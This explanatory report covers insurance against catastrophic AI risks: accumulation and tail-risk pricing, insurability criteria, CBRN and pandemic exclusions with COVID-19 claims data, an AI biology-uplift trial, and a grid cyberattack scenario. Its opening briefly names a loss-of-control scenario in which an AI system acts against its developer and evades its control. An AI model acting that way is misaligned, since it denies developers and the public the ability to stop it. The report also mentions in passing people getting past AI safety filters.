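# Insuring catastrophic AI risks: weapons misuse, infrastructure collapse and loss of control

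## How insurance works and why rare, very large losses strain it

Insurance against catastrophic AI risk covers disasters that artificial intelligence causes or makes possible and that could cost more than insurers can pay. Such disasters are tail risks, meaning they are very unlikely in any one year but would cause very large losses. Insurers have dealt with tail risks before, in nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics, with mixed results and often with government help.

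Discussion of AI disasters centers on three scenarios. In weapons misuse, someone uses an AI system to help make and release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. In an infrastructure collapse, an AI error or an AI-driven cyberattack stops a system that much of the economy depends on, such as electricity, cloud computing or payments. In a loss of control, an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot promptly stop it.

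California's 2025 act on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The model must also have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evaded the control of its developer or user, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A power failure caused by an AI system's accidental error would not meet this definition, though it could cost just as much.

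Whether insurance can help with catastrophic AI risks depends on who suffers the loss, who is legally liable for it, whether anyone can price it, and who pays once the cover runs out.

### What a policy pays, and for whose loss

An insurance policy swaps an uncertain loss for a certain payment. The policyholder pays a premium, usually once a year, and the insurer promises to pay for the kinds of loss the policy describes. The policyholder normally bears the first part of each loss, called the retention. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named cause or kind of loss from coverage.

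Suppose an AI developer buys cover with a $10 million retention and a $200 million limit above it, and a court then orders the developer to pay $500 million in damages. The developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $200 million, and the developer owes the remaining $290 million. If it cannot pay that, it is judgment-proof, the legal term for a party unable to pay the damages a court could award, and the victims are not fully compensated.

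The insurer may also have bought reinsurance, which covers an insurer's own losses and works in the same layers. If a reinsurer had agreed to pay everything above the insurer's first $50 million, the $200 million claim would cost the insurer $50 million and the reinsurer $150 million. Reinsurance spreads a large loss over more companies, often in several countries, but it doesn't cover losses above the original policy's limit.

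The damages in this example are a third-party loss, meaning money the policyholder owes to somebody else. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as a burned building or the income a business loses while it is shut. The same event can produce both kinds of claim, and they behave very differently.

A cyberattack on a power grid might close a food factory for a week. If the factory's own policy covers income lost to power failures and no exclusion applies, its insurer pays whether or not anyone was at fault. That insurer can then usually take over the factory's right to sue whoever was at fault. The AI developer's liability insurer, however, owes nothing unless the developer is legally responsible. The developer may have taken reasonable care, the attacker may have no money, and it may be impossible to prove which AI system did the damage. Victims of an enormous loss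 may therefore receive nothing from liability insurance, even if the developer has generous cover.

### Why a shared cause makes the same cover ten times dearer

Insurers can promise each policyholder far more than that policyholder pays because most policyholders do not claim in the same year. If an insurer has 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance every year of a $1 million loss, then on average 100 policyholders will claim each year. Their claims will total $100 million, so the insurer must collect at least $10,000 a year from each policy.

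That covers only an average year. For worse years the insurer needs capital, its own money held in reserve. Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers, sets the minimum using a measure called value-at-risk, with 99.5% confidence over one year (EIOPA, *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*). This means an insurer should survive all losses except those that come less than once in 200 years, as Skadden's *The Standard Formula* (2024) explains. Investors want a return on this capital. This example assumes a return of 10% a year and leaves out the insurer's running costs.

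If the losses are independent, meaning that one policyholder's loss doesn't make another's more or less likely, the total varies little from year to year. The number of claims has a standard deviation of about 10, so a 1-in-200 year brings about 126 claims, roughly 2.6 standard deviations above the average. If a single cause instead triggers every loss at once, each policyholder still faces a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and the average yearly total is still $100 million. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other.

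| | Independent losses | One cause triggers them all |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total per year | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1-in-200-year total | about $126 million | $10 billion |
| Capital held above the expected total | about $26 million | $9.9 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 10% | about $2.6 million | $990 million |
| Premium per policy | about $10,300 | $109,000 |

Individual policyholders are no riskier in the right-hand column. The entire difference in price is the cost of holding capital that goes unused in almost every year.

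Insurers call this accumulation risk, the chance that one cause produces claims under many policies at once. Even a small amount matters. Suppose that a tenth of the expected losses come from a single event that has a 1% chance of happening each year and hits 1,000 of the policies, while the other claims stay independent. The 1-in-200-year total rises to about $1.1 billion, and the premium nearly doubles, to about $19,900.

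AI systems are prone to accumulation because so many businesses run on the same few models. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers cannot afford a mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Reinsurance offers less relief here than usual, since many insurers would be claiming on the same reinsurers at the same time. Not every customer of a faulty model would suffer a loss, so real exposures lie somewhere between the two columns, but nobody has the claims history to say where.

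The 1-in-200 rule can also leave out tail risks. Suppose the shared cause strikes once in 1,000 years instead of once in 100. The chance of any loss is now below the rule's 0.5% threshold, so the 1-in-200-year total, for this risk taken alone, is zero. An insurer could satisfy the rule while holding no capital against a $10 billion loss. The premium would look cheap, but the insurer could pay little of the claim if the loss occurred. Careful insurers consider rarer losses than the law requires, but the common benchmarks of 1 in 100 and 1 in 250 years would miss this event as well. In practice, such an insurer is protected by a low limit or an exclusion.

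### Pricing a loss without knowing its probability

The example assumed a 1% chance of a claim. An insurer with 10,000 independent policies could check that figure against one year's claims. Around 100 claims would confirm it, and 200 would refute it. Insurers cannot check the probability of a catastrophe this way.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) suggests a policy limit of about $2 billion or more if governments make the leading AI developers carry catastrophe cover. If a disaster would use up the whole limit of a single $2 billion policy, the fair premium, before any charge for capital or costs, is the yearly probability of that disaster times $2 billion. That is $200,000 at a probability of 1 in 10,000, $2 million at 1 in 1,000, and $20 million at 1 in 100.

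Informed estimates have differed almost as widely as this hundredfold range before. Trout reports that insurers and a US government study once differed fiftyfold on the frequency of serious reactor accidents. Averaging the two probabilities does not help much, because the higher one largely determines the price. An underwriter who thinks 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 equally likely should charge $10.1 million, about half the price for the worse case and fifty times the price for the better one.

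Experience settles the question too slowly to be useful. If the true chance is 1 in 100 a year, there is an 82% probability that 20 years will pass without a disaster. Those 20 years would lower the underwriter's probability for the worse case only from 50% to about 45%, and the fair premium from $10.1 million to about $9 million. These figures also assume that the risk stays constant, but the risk from AI will change over two decades.

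Typical premiums for cyber insurance run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit, according to Trout, whose conversations with insurers suggest 6% to 10% for AI catastrophe cover of a few hundred million dollars. He expects cover to be unavailable much above $500 million. A high quote is weak evidence of a high probability of disaster, because the premium also has to cover the cost of holding capital. If the AI prices reflected probability alone, they would imply a disaster every 10 to 17 years. But if the insurer had to hold capital for nearly the whole $2 billion, at the same 10% a year, the capital alone would cost around $200 million. The full premium would then be about $200 million if the chance of disaster were 1 in 10,000 and $218 million if it were 1 in 100. On those assumptions, a hundredfold difference in the estimated probability changes the premium by only about 9%. An insurer with many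 unrelated kinds of business can use the same capital to back several of them and charge less, but its quote would still be a poor guide to the probability.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) calls the complaint about a shortage of data distracting and misleading. He argues that every new risk starts without a loss history, and that an AI system is much cheaper to stress-test than a nuclear reactor. He worries more that the technology may change faster than anyone can learn from its losses. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance start-up, so he has an interest in the market's success.) He is right that testing produces information, such as whether a model will help with a dangerous task. But estimating a yearly probability also requires knowing how many people will try the task and how many of them would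 succeed outside the test, which testing cannot show.

### Berliner's nine criteria

The usual checklist for deciding whether private insurers can take on a risk comes from Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, who published it in 1982. Of its nine criteria, five are actuarial and concern the behavior of the losses, two concern the market, and two concern society and the law.

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (2025) applies the checklist to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Jia, Eling and Wang wrote it for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank.

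| Criterion | What insurers need | Jia and colleagues on generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness of losses | Losses that happen by chance, at a rate someone can identify | Hard to judge where nobody has systematically validated the system |
| Maximum possible loss | A worst case within the insurer's means | **Stands out as a problem:** bad code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
| Average loss | A moderate cost per incident | **Stands out as a problem:** misinformation and regulatory fines can be very costly |
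| Loss frequency | Enough losses, among similar policyholders, to measure | Little data now; enough losses likely in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | A policyholder who knows little more than the insurer | **Stands out as a problem:** insurers struggle to verify how businesses manage the risk |
| Adequate premiums | A price that covers losses and costs and that buyers can afford | Uncertainty adds to the price, which hurts smaller firms |
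| Acceptable limits | Limits high enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high ones |
| Public policy | Cover that fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
| Legal permissibility | Cover that the law allows and can define | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

Jia and colleagues also give each criterion a color. Red means "violation of insurability under traditional insurance models", and they give it only to actuarial criteria. So they judge that the most serious problems lie in the losses themselves and in what insurers can find out about them. Their survey also found demand for cover. Of 600 people who make insurance decisions for businesses in six countries, more than 90% saw a need for cover against AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it.

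Information asymmetry causes two problems. Moral hazard means that a party has less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. Adverse selection means that the riskiest customers tend to be the most eager to buy insurance. The survey offers some evidence of this, since firms that used generative AI heavily, or had already had a severe failure, were more interested in cover than others. The CSIS paper shows why underwriters also have trouble estimating an average loss. AI cases so far range from 812 Canadian dollars, over false information from an airline's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

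These verdicts are about generative AI in ordinary business use, not catastrophes alone. The typical claim there concerns a wrong answer, a copied image or a faked voice. By its own account, the assessment is also subjective and open to debate.

Some of the entries would change for the three disaster scenarios. There would be no hope of measuring loss frequency in the medium term, since a disaster common enough to measure would no longer be a tail risk. The maximum loss would be a bigger problem, because a business can add up its possible fines but nobody can put a ceiling on the losses from an engineered epidemic. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, already attribute insurers' reluctance to offer high limits to tail risk and legal ambiguity, and both are more severe in these scenarios.

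Information asymmetry might shrink, though, because only a handful of companies train frontier models, and an insurer with a large sum at stake in one of them has good reason to send in engineers. Insurers will not scrutinize a thousand small firms using chatbots that closely. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

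### Known and unknown unknowns

Insurers sell some coverage for rare disasters at a profit, although Berliner's checklist can make such insurance look hopeless. To find out when this works, Trout compared four markets: cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. His main measure was the loss ratio, which is claims paid as a share of premiums earned. Insurers typically aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

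He concludes that how well insurers cope depends on whether they had thought of the risk at all. He finds that they have competently priced "known unknowns", risks they recognize but cannot measure well, even with very little data. "Unknown unknowns", risks they had never considered, have caused ruinous losses, and insurers have soon afterwards withdrawn cover or raised premiums sharply.

COVID-19 is a good test because it hit both kinds of insurer. Life insurers had pandemics in their models and came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many believed their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise.

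The distinction is useful, but it is weaker evidence than it may seem. The profitable markets stayed profitable partly because insurers capped what they would pay, as Trout acknowledges for both nuclear and cyber cover. Pricing the first part of a disaster's losses well is not evidence that insurers can price all of them. The labels are also much easier to apply after the event. Insurers knew about terrorism before September 11, 2001, and had paid for attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars, but they had not imagined an attack as large as the one that day. In Trout's defense, governments and financial markets had not imagined it either.

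All three AI scenarios are in one sense known unknowns, because they appear in a California statute, but they are not known unknowns to an underwriter who has never considered them. Trout argues that insurers now carry silent exposure to AI catastrophes. Silent cover exists only because a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, so nobody has priced it. For example, a property policy that covers fire whatever the cause may well cover a fire started by an AI system, even though the insurer collected no premium for that possibility and holds no capital against it.

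Trout sees a cheap remedy in scenario exercises, in which insurers work through an imagined disaster and estimate what they would owe. These exercises would at least make insurers aware of the risk, but may not lead them to cover it. Before 2000, warnings that computers would fail at the change of date led insurers to press their customers to fix the fault, but also to exclude it from their policies. Trout expects insurers who become aware of AI catastrophes to write exclusions too, unless they face some outside pressure.

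## A biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack aided by AI

Insurers wrote most of their exclusions for CBRN weapons years before AI became a concern. The Geneva Association and IFTRIP, a forum of national terrorism insurance schemes, find in *Insurance and Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risks* (2025) that most property and casualty policies, a broad class that includes liability and business cover, exclude such losses or pay only a small part of them. The reinsurance contracts behind those policies do the same. The main exceptions are in countries such as France and Spain, where the law makes property cover mandatory.

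These exclusions depend on the weapon or the disease, not on how the attacker learned to produce it, so AI help would rarely change which policies pay. It could change how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, and it gives victims another party to sue, the AI developer.

The size of the loss depends mainly on whether the weapon spreads on its own. A chemical or radiological attack harms the people and buildings near the release. An engineered pandemic spreads from person to person across borders, and much of its cost comes from the measures governments take to slow it.

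### A contained attack

Past attacks have mostly been small. A University of Maryland database, which the Geneva Association and IFTRIP use, lists 273 successful CBRN attacks by terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups between 1990 and 2023. Nearly 90% involved chemicals. The agents killed 453 people in total, none of them through nuclear material. Another 293 plots ended before any release. A nuclear explosion would be confined to one region, but it could destroy a city and cause losses above any private insurer's limit.

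Life and health insurers would pay many of the claims for deaths and injuries, since their policies seldom exclude such attacks. The sums would usually be manageable. After someone mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, medical spending came to about $177 million.

Workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt or fall ill because of their work, is more exposed. US state laws generally bar insurers from excluding terrorism or particular weapons from this coverage. An attack on one large office could therefore produce hundreds of claims under a single employer's policy, and the insurer could not cap its losses with a low policy limit.

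Owners of contaminated buildings are in a worse position, because the usual exclusions apply to their policies. Decontamination after the anthrax letters cost about $320 million. The US government paid most of it only because most of the contamination was on federal property. A private landlord with a standard exclusion would have had to pay the full cost of the work.

Business interruption insurance, which replaces income a business loses while it cannot trade, would not cover many of the firms that lose income. The 2018 nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury, England, reportedly cost well over £150 million, mostly in lost tourism and trade and in police and military spending. Most business interruption policies pay only if the insured property is damaged, so an undamaged café that lost customers because it was near the police cordon would have had no claim, even without a weapons exclusion.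 Event cancellation losses would be modest, since only events near the release would have to stop.

The developer's own liability policy may be the least clear of all. Lloyd's, the London market where insurers share large risks, requires its members to exclude nuclear, chemical, biological and radioactive weapons from their policies, according to Lloyd's *War & NCBR Exposures*. Most classes of liability insurance are exempt from this rule, but cyber insurance and workers' compensation are not. American insurers can add a standard exclusion to a general liability policy, as PropertyCasualty360's *CG 21 84 01 15 Exclusion Of Certified Nuclear, Biological, Chemical* (2025) explains. The exclusion applies only to "certified" attacks, which the government has formally declared to be terrorism under its terrorism insurance program. A developer might therefore have silent cover, which the policy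 neither states nor excludes, for an attack that is never certified. Lloyd's warns its members against silent cover because a court may read it more widely than the insurer intended.

### What COVID-19 cost insurers

COVID-19 is the best available guide to the insured losses from an engineered pandemic. By September 2021 it had cost insurers about $44 billion, according to the broker Howden (reported in Gallin, 2022, *COVID-19 the third costliest catastrophe event for re/insurers, says Howden*). Only Hurricane Katrina and the attacks of September 11, 2001 had cost them more. Early warnings had put the loss at $100 billion.

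Nobody has published an agreed breakdown of insured COVID-19 losses by line of insurance. Howden counted $5.5 billion of life claims in the first nine months of 2021, after $3.5 billion in 2020, as Reuters reported in *Life insurers adapt pandemic risk models after claims jump* (2022). But *Global Claims COVID-19 Pulse Survey 2021* (2021), from the large life reinsurer RGA, gives $40 billion to $60 billion as a conservative estimate of total life losses. The figures probably differ because Howden added up claims that companies had reported as COVID-19 deaths. For the other lines, the most detailed worldwide figures are an early forecast by the bank UBS, published in Intelligent Insurer's *How COVID-19 insured losses map across to company exposures*.

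| Line | Insured loss | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Life | $9 billion | Reported claims to September 2021 (Howden) |
| Life | $40–60 billion | Estimated total (RGA) |
| All property and casualty lines | about $33 billion | Reported claims to September 2021 (Howden) |
| Business interruption | $7–22 billion | Early forecast (UBS) |
| Trade credit, which pays when customers default | $8–16 billion | Early forecast (UBS) |
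| Event cancellation | $5–7 billion | Early forecast (UBS) |
| Workers' compensation | $4–6 billion | Early forecast (UBS) |
| Travel | $2–3 billion | Early forecast (UBS) |

Event cancellation insurance was a clear example of accumulation during the Covid-19 pandemic. *Covid-19 losses settle, but pandemic effects linger* quotes an Allianz manager saying that the pandemic triggered basically all film, production and live event policies in the world. Event cancellation made up 31% of Lloyd's expected Covid-19 payments, more than all property cover, according to preliminary figures in *COVID-19 will see historic losses across the global insurance industry*.

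Workers' compensation was the hardest line to forecast. In April 2020 an American industry model estimated its cost at anywhere from $3 billion to $82 billion, according to a presentation published by the Casualty Actuarial Society. The cost depended on how many workers caught COVID-19 and died, and how many infections would count as work-related. A nurse may be able to show that she caught the virus at work, but an office worker who takes the bus usually cannot. Property contamination mattered much less, because a building needs little repair after an outbreak.

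Even cyber insurance claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes largely to criminals exploiting people's fear and the hurried move to working from home. An insurer that counts only its life and health policies would therefore underestimate what a pandemic could cost it.

### Why life insurers coped

*Covid-19* (Richter and Wilson, 2020) explains that before the pandemic, many insurers tested themselves every year against two past outbreaks, with the SARS epidemic of 2002 as the mild case and the influenza pandemic of 1918 as the extreme one. These insurers typically concluded that falling financial markets would cost them far more than death claims. Trout notes that European solvency rules also require life insurers to hold capital against a pandemic.

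Life insurers also paid out less because most victims in 2020 were older people, who typically do not have life insurance. Deaths among insured Americans were 12% above average that year. Insurers require medical checks before selling a policy, so their customers were already healthier than the population as a whole. Many also sell annuities, which pay an income for life, so early deaths reduce annuity payments while increasing life insurance payouts, as Asia Insurance Review points out. Health insurers had some relief as well, because governments paid for testing and isolation and patients postponed other treatment.

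In 2021 the Delta variant reached more young and unvaccinated people, and the advantage shrank. The Dutch insurer Aegon paid $111 million in death claims in the Americas in one quarter, up from $31 million a year earlier, according to Reuters.

An engineered disease might eliminate the advantage. If an insurer covers a million people for $500,000 each and 2,000 of them die in a normal year, it pays $1 billion in claims. A 12% rise in deaths would add $120 million. A disease that infected a third of the policyholders, about the share of the world's population that the 1918 influenza infected, and killed 3% of those infected would cause 10,000 extra deaths and add $5 billion in claims. The insurer's investments would probably be falling at the same time.

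Insurers had considered a pandemic that kills young adults, because the 1918 influenza killed many people aged 20 to 40. They expected the cost to stay limited because most of the deaths would occur in poorer countries, where few people have life insurance. But an attacker could release a disease in New York or London. Richter and Wilson also report that most companies refused to model anything like the medieval plague, which killed around a third of Europe. The companies thought medicine had improved too much for that, and that a scenario was useful only if the company could survive it. This is sensible for managing a company, but it means that life insurers' success during COVID-19 is no evidence that they could pay for the worst engineered pandemics.

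### How courts read business interruption policies

Insurers that covered lost income had expected pandemic claims to be small, because most of their policies required property damage and the others had strict limits. The lockdowns upset that expectation, and the Geneva Association (2020) concluded that nobody can predict or model this kind of government response. *Insurers Can Absorb Customer Health and Life Claims* (2020) reports the association's calculation that insurers would need to collect business interruption premiums for 150 years to make up the world's projected loss of output in 2020.

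Whether a closed business was paid depended on the exact wording of its policy. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, brought a test case on behalf of policyholders, which the UK Supreme Court decided in January 2021. Some policies had "disease clauses", which applied if a disease occurred within a certain distance of the premises. Insurers argued for a much narrower reading, but the court held that a single case of COVID-19 inside that radius was enough for the clause to cover the resulting loss. JD Supra reported that the case could affect some 700 types of policy and 370,000 policyholders. By March 2023, insurers had paid about £1.7 billion to nearly 38,000 policyholders, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023).

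American businesses mostly lost when they sued their insurers over business interruption from COVID-19. Their policies usually required "direct physical loss of or damage to property", and insurers argued that a virus doesn't damage property. By December 2021, federal trial courts had sided with insurers in over 95% of 570 rulings on early motions to dismiss, and state courts in over 76% of 176, according to JD Supra's *COVID-19 Business Interruption Coverage Litigation*.

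Pennsylvania's highest court gave the typical reasoning in a 2024 case about a dental practice, requiring a physical change to the property that made repair, rebuilding or replacement necessary. North Carolina's highest court decided the other way that year, for a group of restaurants. Their policies neither defined "direct physical loss" nor excluded viruses, so the court resolved the ambiguity in the policyholders' favor, ABC News reported in *North Carolina justices rule for restaurants in COVID-19 claims*. On the same day, the court ruled against a clothing chain whose policy excluded contamination. Vermont's highest court held in 2022 that such losses might be covered.

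In September 2026 a federal judge relied on the North Carolina decision to rule for four more businesses, according to Mealey's *Judge Rules For Durham, N.C. Restaurants As To Liability* (2026). The law firm Robinson Cole was therefore slightly premature in declaring such lawsuits over in *COVID-19 Business Interruption Cases Reach the End of the Road* (2025).

Some biological, chemical or radiological attacks might satisfy even Pennsylvania's test for physical damage. Anthrax spores or radioactive dust can make a building unusable until specialists clean or replace parts of it. That looks much more like physical damage than contamination by a virus that dies within days. To avoid paying, insurers would then have to rely on their exclusions.

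### Exclusions for weapons and for disease

The weapons exclusions are broad. The *Institute Radioactive Contamination, Chemical, Biological, Bio-Chemical and Electromagnetic Weapons Exclusion Clause* (2003), a standard clause for marine cargo, excludes any loss or liability that its listed causes "directly or indirectly" bring about or contribute to. It also overrides any conflicting term in the policy.

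Disease exclusions became common much later. On March 30, 2020, the Lloyd's Market Association, which drafts model wordings for insurers at Lloyd's, published one for property reinsurance, *Communicable Disease Exclusion (Property Treaty Reinsurance)* (2020). That spring it also published exclusions for property policies, for marine and energy liability, and for the reinsurance of liability policies, the last in *Communicable Disease Exclusion (Casualty Treaty Reinsurance)* (2020). Insurers were free to change or ignore these wordings, but Howden found such exclusions in widespread use by 2022. Property and casualty insurers reported $1.2 billion of COVID-19 claims in the first nine months of 2021, down from over $30 billion in 2020.

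The model *Communicable Disease Endorsement* for property policies excludes any loss that arises from a communicable disease, or happens at the same time or "in any sequence" with one. It also excludes losses from "the fear or threat (whether actual or perceived)" of a disease. A restaurant that closed because of a rumored outbreak would have no claim, even if the rumor were false.

Together, the two kinds of exclusion leave few gaps. The Lloyd's rule applies only to biological material "used as a weapon", so an accidental laboratory leak would fall outside it. If nobody could establish whether a release was deliberate, an insurer might struggle to prove that a weapons exclusion applied. The disease exclusion has no test of intent, so it could apply whether or not the release was deliberate. The weapons exclusion also applies to chemical attacks, which fall outside the disease exclusion.

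The exclusion for liability reinsurance is the most relevant to AI developers. An insurer could still agree to cover a developer's liability for a pandemic, but if its reinsurer uses the model wording, the insurer would bear the whole claim itself. That gives it a strong reason to copy the exclusion into the developer's policy.

### Evidence on how much AI helps

An underwriter pricing a developer's liability needs to know how much more often attackers succeed with AI than without it. The best public evidence comes from a randomized trial in a Massachusetts laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without teachers on five tasks that represent the skills for building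 a virus from a known genetic sequence.

The researchers let 77 participants use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

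The AI may still have helped. In the AI group, 69% completed a cell-culture task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference close to statistical significance. AI users also got further on 21 of the 22 steps researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence after the trial and estimated that AI made success in the central tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. For a typical single task, they estimated 1.42 times, with an upper bound of 2.62.

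The trial was also too small to support a firm conclusion that AI did not help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the work and had a seat on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

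An underwriter could reasonably infer from the trial by Hong and colleagues that in mid-2025 a chatbot did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. The trial gives much less information about attacks today. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They tested beginners working alone, not trained biologists or organized groups, and supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants also did not have to combine the steps into a complete project. Some of these differences would raise the estimated effect of AI and others would lower it.

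Developers also publish system cards, documents that report a new model's test results, and some use them to judge whether the model has crossed a risk threshold for biological or chemical weapons. An underwriter can use these judgments to identify which models need closer attention, but they don't include a yearly probability of attack, and they come from the company that wants to buy the insurance.

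### Why the developer's share is hard to price

If a criminal uses a model to carry out an attack, courts may decide that the crime relieves the model's developer of responsibility. Even if they do not, victims would have to prove that the attacker would not have caused the same harm without the model.

The trial's estimates show how difficult this could be. Suppose that 100 attackers would succeed without AI and 132 with it, as the trial estimated for the central tasks. AI is responsible for 32 of the 132 successes, or 24%. At the top of the interval, where AI makes success 2.35 times as likely, its share is 57%, and at the bottom it is zero. American civil courts generally require proof that something more likely than not caused the harm. On statistics alone, a victim could meet that standard only if AI at least doubled the chance of success. The central estimate of 1.32 times is well below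 that threshold, although the top of the interval is above it.

The AI's contribution could be clearer in individual cases. Saved conversations might show that a model corrected a mistake the attacker had failed to fix for months, or only that it repeated textbook information. The developer would have no record if the attacker ran a downloadable model on a private computer. If the attacker used several models, victims would have to argue about which one made a difference.

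Insurers cannot check for AI misuse the way they check a factory for missing sprinklers, because attackers hide their purpose and the developer holds the records of what its users ask. The developer could report how many dangerous requests it blocked, but a high count could mean either that the filters work well or that many people are trying to get past them. The count would also omit every dangerous request that the filters missed.

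To estimate the expected annual payout, an underwriter would have to multiply the number of serious attempts each year, the chance that each succeeds, the chance that a court holds the developer liable, and the resulting payment. The trial gives a rough idea of how AI affects the chance of success for beginners. It provides no data on the number of attempts, which AI might increase by making a difficult project seem possible.

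The last factor, the payment, differs greatly between the two kinds of attack. A $500 million policy, close to the most that Trout expects insurers to offer, would comfortably cover losses like those in Salisbury. COVID-19 was associated with 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to World Health Organization figures that Swiss Re cites. For that many deaths, the same policy would pay about $34 each.

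### Which losses insurers could cover

Lost income is the clearest uninsurable loss in a pandemic. Businesses everywhere claim at once, so insurers cannot use premiums from one region to pay for losses in another. Governments may also close businesses more readily, or for longer, if they know that insurers will pay, a problem Richter and Wilson call external moral hazard. Politicians may also try to change the contracts afterwards. During COVID-19, legislators in eight US states introduced bills to make insurers pay business interruption claims despite policy exclusions.

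A policy could avoid some of this by paying when an outbreak reaches a measured size, as the World Bank's pandemic bond did, instead of when a government orders a closure. But the claims would still arrive all at once. The OECD's *Addressing the Protection Gap for Pandemic Risk* (2021) concluded that insurers and reinsurers could not take on this risk alone.

Insurers have less reason to refuse cover for contained attacks. Most past attacks caused losses that insurers could have paid, so a limit on payouts would protect them from the rare disaster without excluding the more likely events. The table sorts each loss by whether insurers could pay it. "Uninsurable" means that private insurers could cover no more than a token share, even at a high price.

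| Loss | Contained attack | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Insurable now | Insurable now at the scale of COVID-19; needs public support if many working-age people die |
| Health | Insurable now | Needs public support |
| Workers' compensation | Insurable now for small attacks; needs public support for large workplaces | Needs public support |
| Property contamination | Insurable with a limit | Insurable with a limit, since cleaning costs are low |
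| Business interruption | Insurable with a limit, close to the release | Uninsurable |
| Event cancellation | Insurable now | Insurable with a low limit |
| AI developer's liability | Insurable with a limit | Uninsurable |

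## A collapse of power, cloud or payment systems

As in a pandemic, most of the cost of an infrastructure collapse would be lost income, much of it at businesses whose own property was undamaged. An AI system running part of the infrastructure could cause a collapse by mistake, or attackers could use AI to break in. One unusually detailed estimate of the resulting insurance claims dates from 2015, before modern AI, and insurers have since tightened some of the policies it examines. It is still useful because it traces each payment to a particular kind of policy.

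### From damaged generators to insurance claims

Lloyd's *Business Blackout* (2015), written with the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical cyberattack on the power grid of the northeastern United States. A hostile group hires programmers, who spend months studying the grid and then plant malware in the control rooms of power plants. Some power companies notice odd traffic on their networks but take it for a fault and don't tell each other. One day in July, the attackers switch off the safety systems and force 50 generators out of step with the grid, causing them to burn out and some to explode.

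Those 50 are only about 7% of the region's large generators, but operators also shut down undamaged ones until they understand the cause. The blackout reaches 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, D.C. Ports stop loading ships, card payments fail and water pumps stop. Power returns to about half the area within three days, but parts of New York City wait up to two weeks. Investigators eventually find the servers that controlled the attack abandoned in several countries, but they never identify the attackers.

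Lloyd's costed three variants, from S1, the mildest, to X1, the most extreme.

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time until 90% of power is back | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Direct losses across the economy | $61 billion | $130 billion | $223 billion |
| Lost US output over five years | $243 billion | $544 billion | $1,024 billion |
| Insured losses | $21.4 billion | $40.0 billion | $71.1 billion |
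| Insured share of lost output | 8.8% | 7.3% | 6.9% |

The insured losses come from many kinds of policy, most of them ordinary property and liability cover.

| Who claims, and for what | S1 | X1 |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies, for damaged generators and lost sales | $4.5 billion | $13.1 billion |
| Suppliers that the power companies sue | $2.3 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Businesses without power, for lost income | $6.8 billion | $25.5 billion |
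| Businesses without power, for lawsuits and spoiled stock | $3.7 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Businesses elsewhere, for missing supplies and shareholder lawsuits | $3.7 billion | $15.3 billion |
| Households and event organizers | $0.5 billion | $0.7 billion |

The largest item depends on a suppliers extension, a clause that covers income a business loses when a utility fails. Lloyd's assumed that 95% of sites insured for $50 million or more had this extension and that smaller sites typically did not. A factory with the extension could claim only after its backup generator ran out of fuel and a waiting period had passed, typically 28 days but sometimes 14 or 7. It would then receive about $600,000 a day on average. Claims therefore stay low until a blackout outlasts these delays, then rise quickly.

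The extension also covers only power failures caused by fire, lightning, explosion or an aircraft crash. The researchers deliberately included fires and explosions in the scenario and assumed insurers would have to treat burned-out generators as fire damage. If attackers or a malfunctioning AI system kept the same generators switched off without burning anything, businesses could lose just as much income and have no claim under this clause. On the other hand, the S1 total would rise by at least $5.5 billion if policyholders won the disputes that Lloyd's expected insurers to win.

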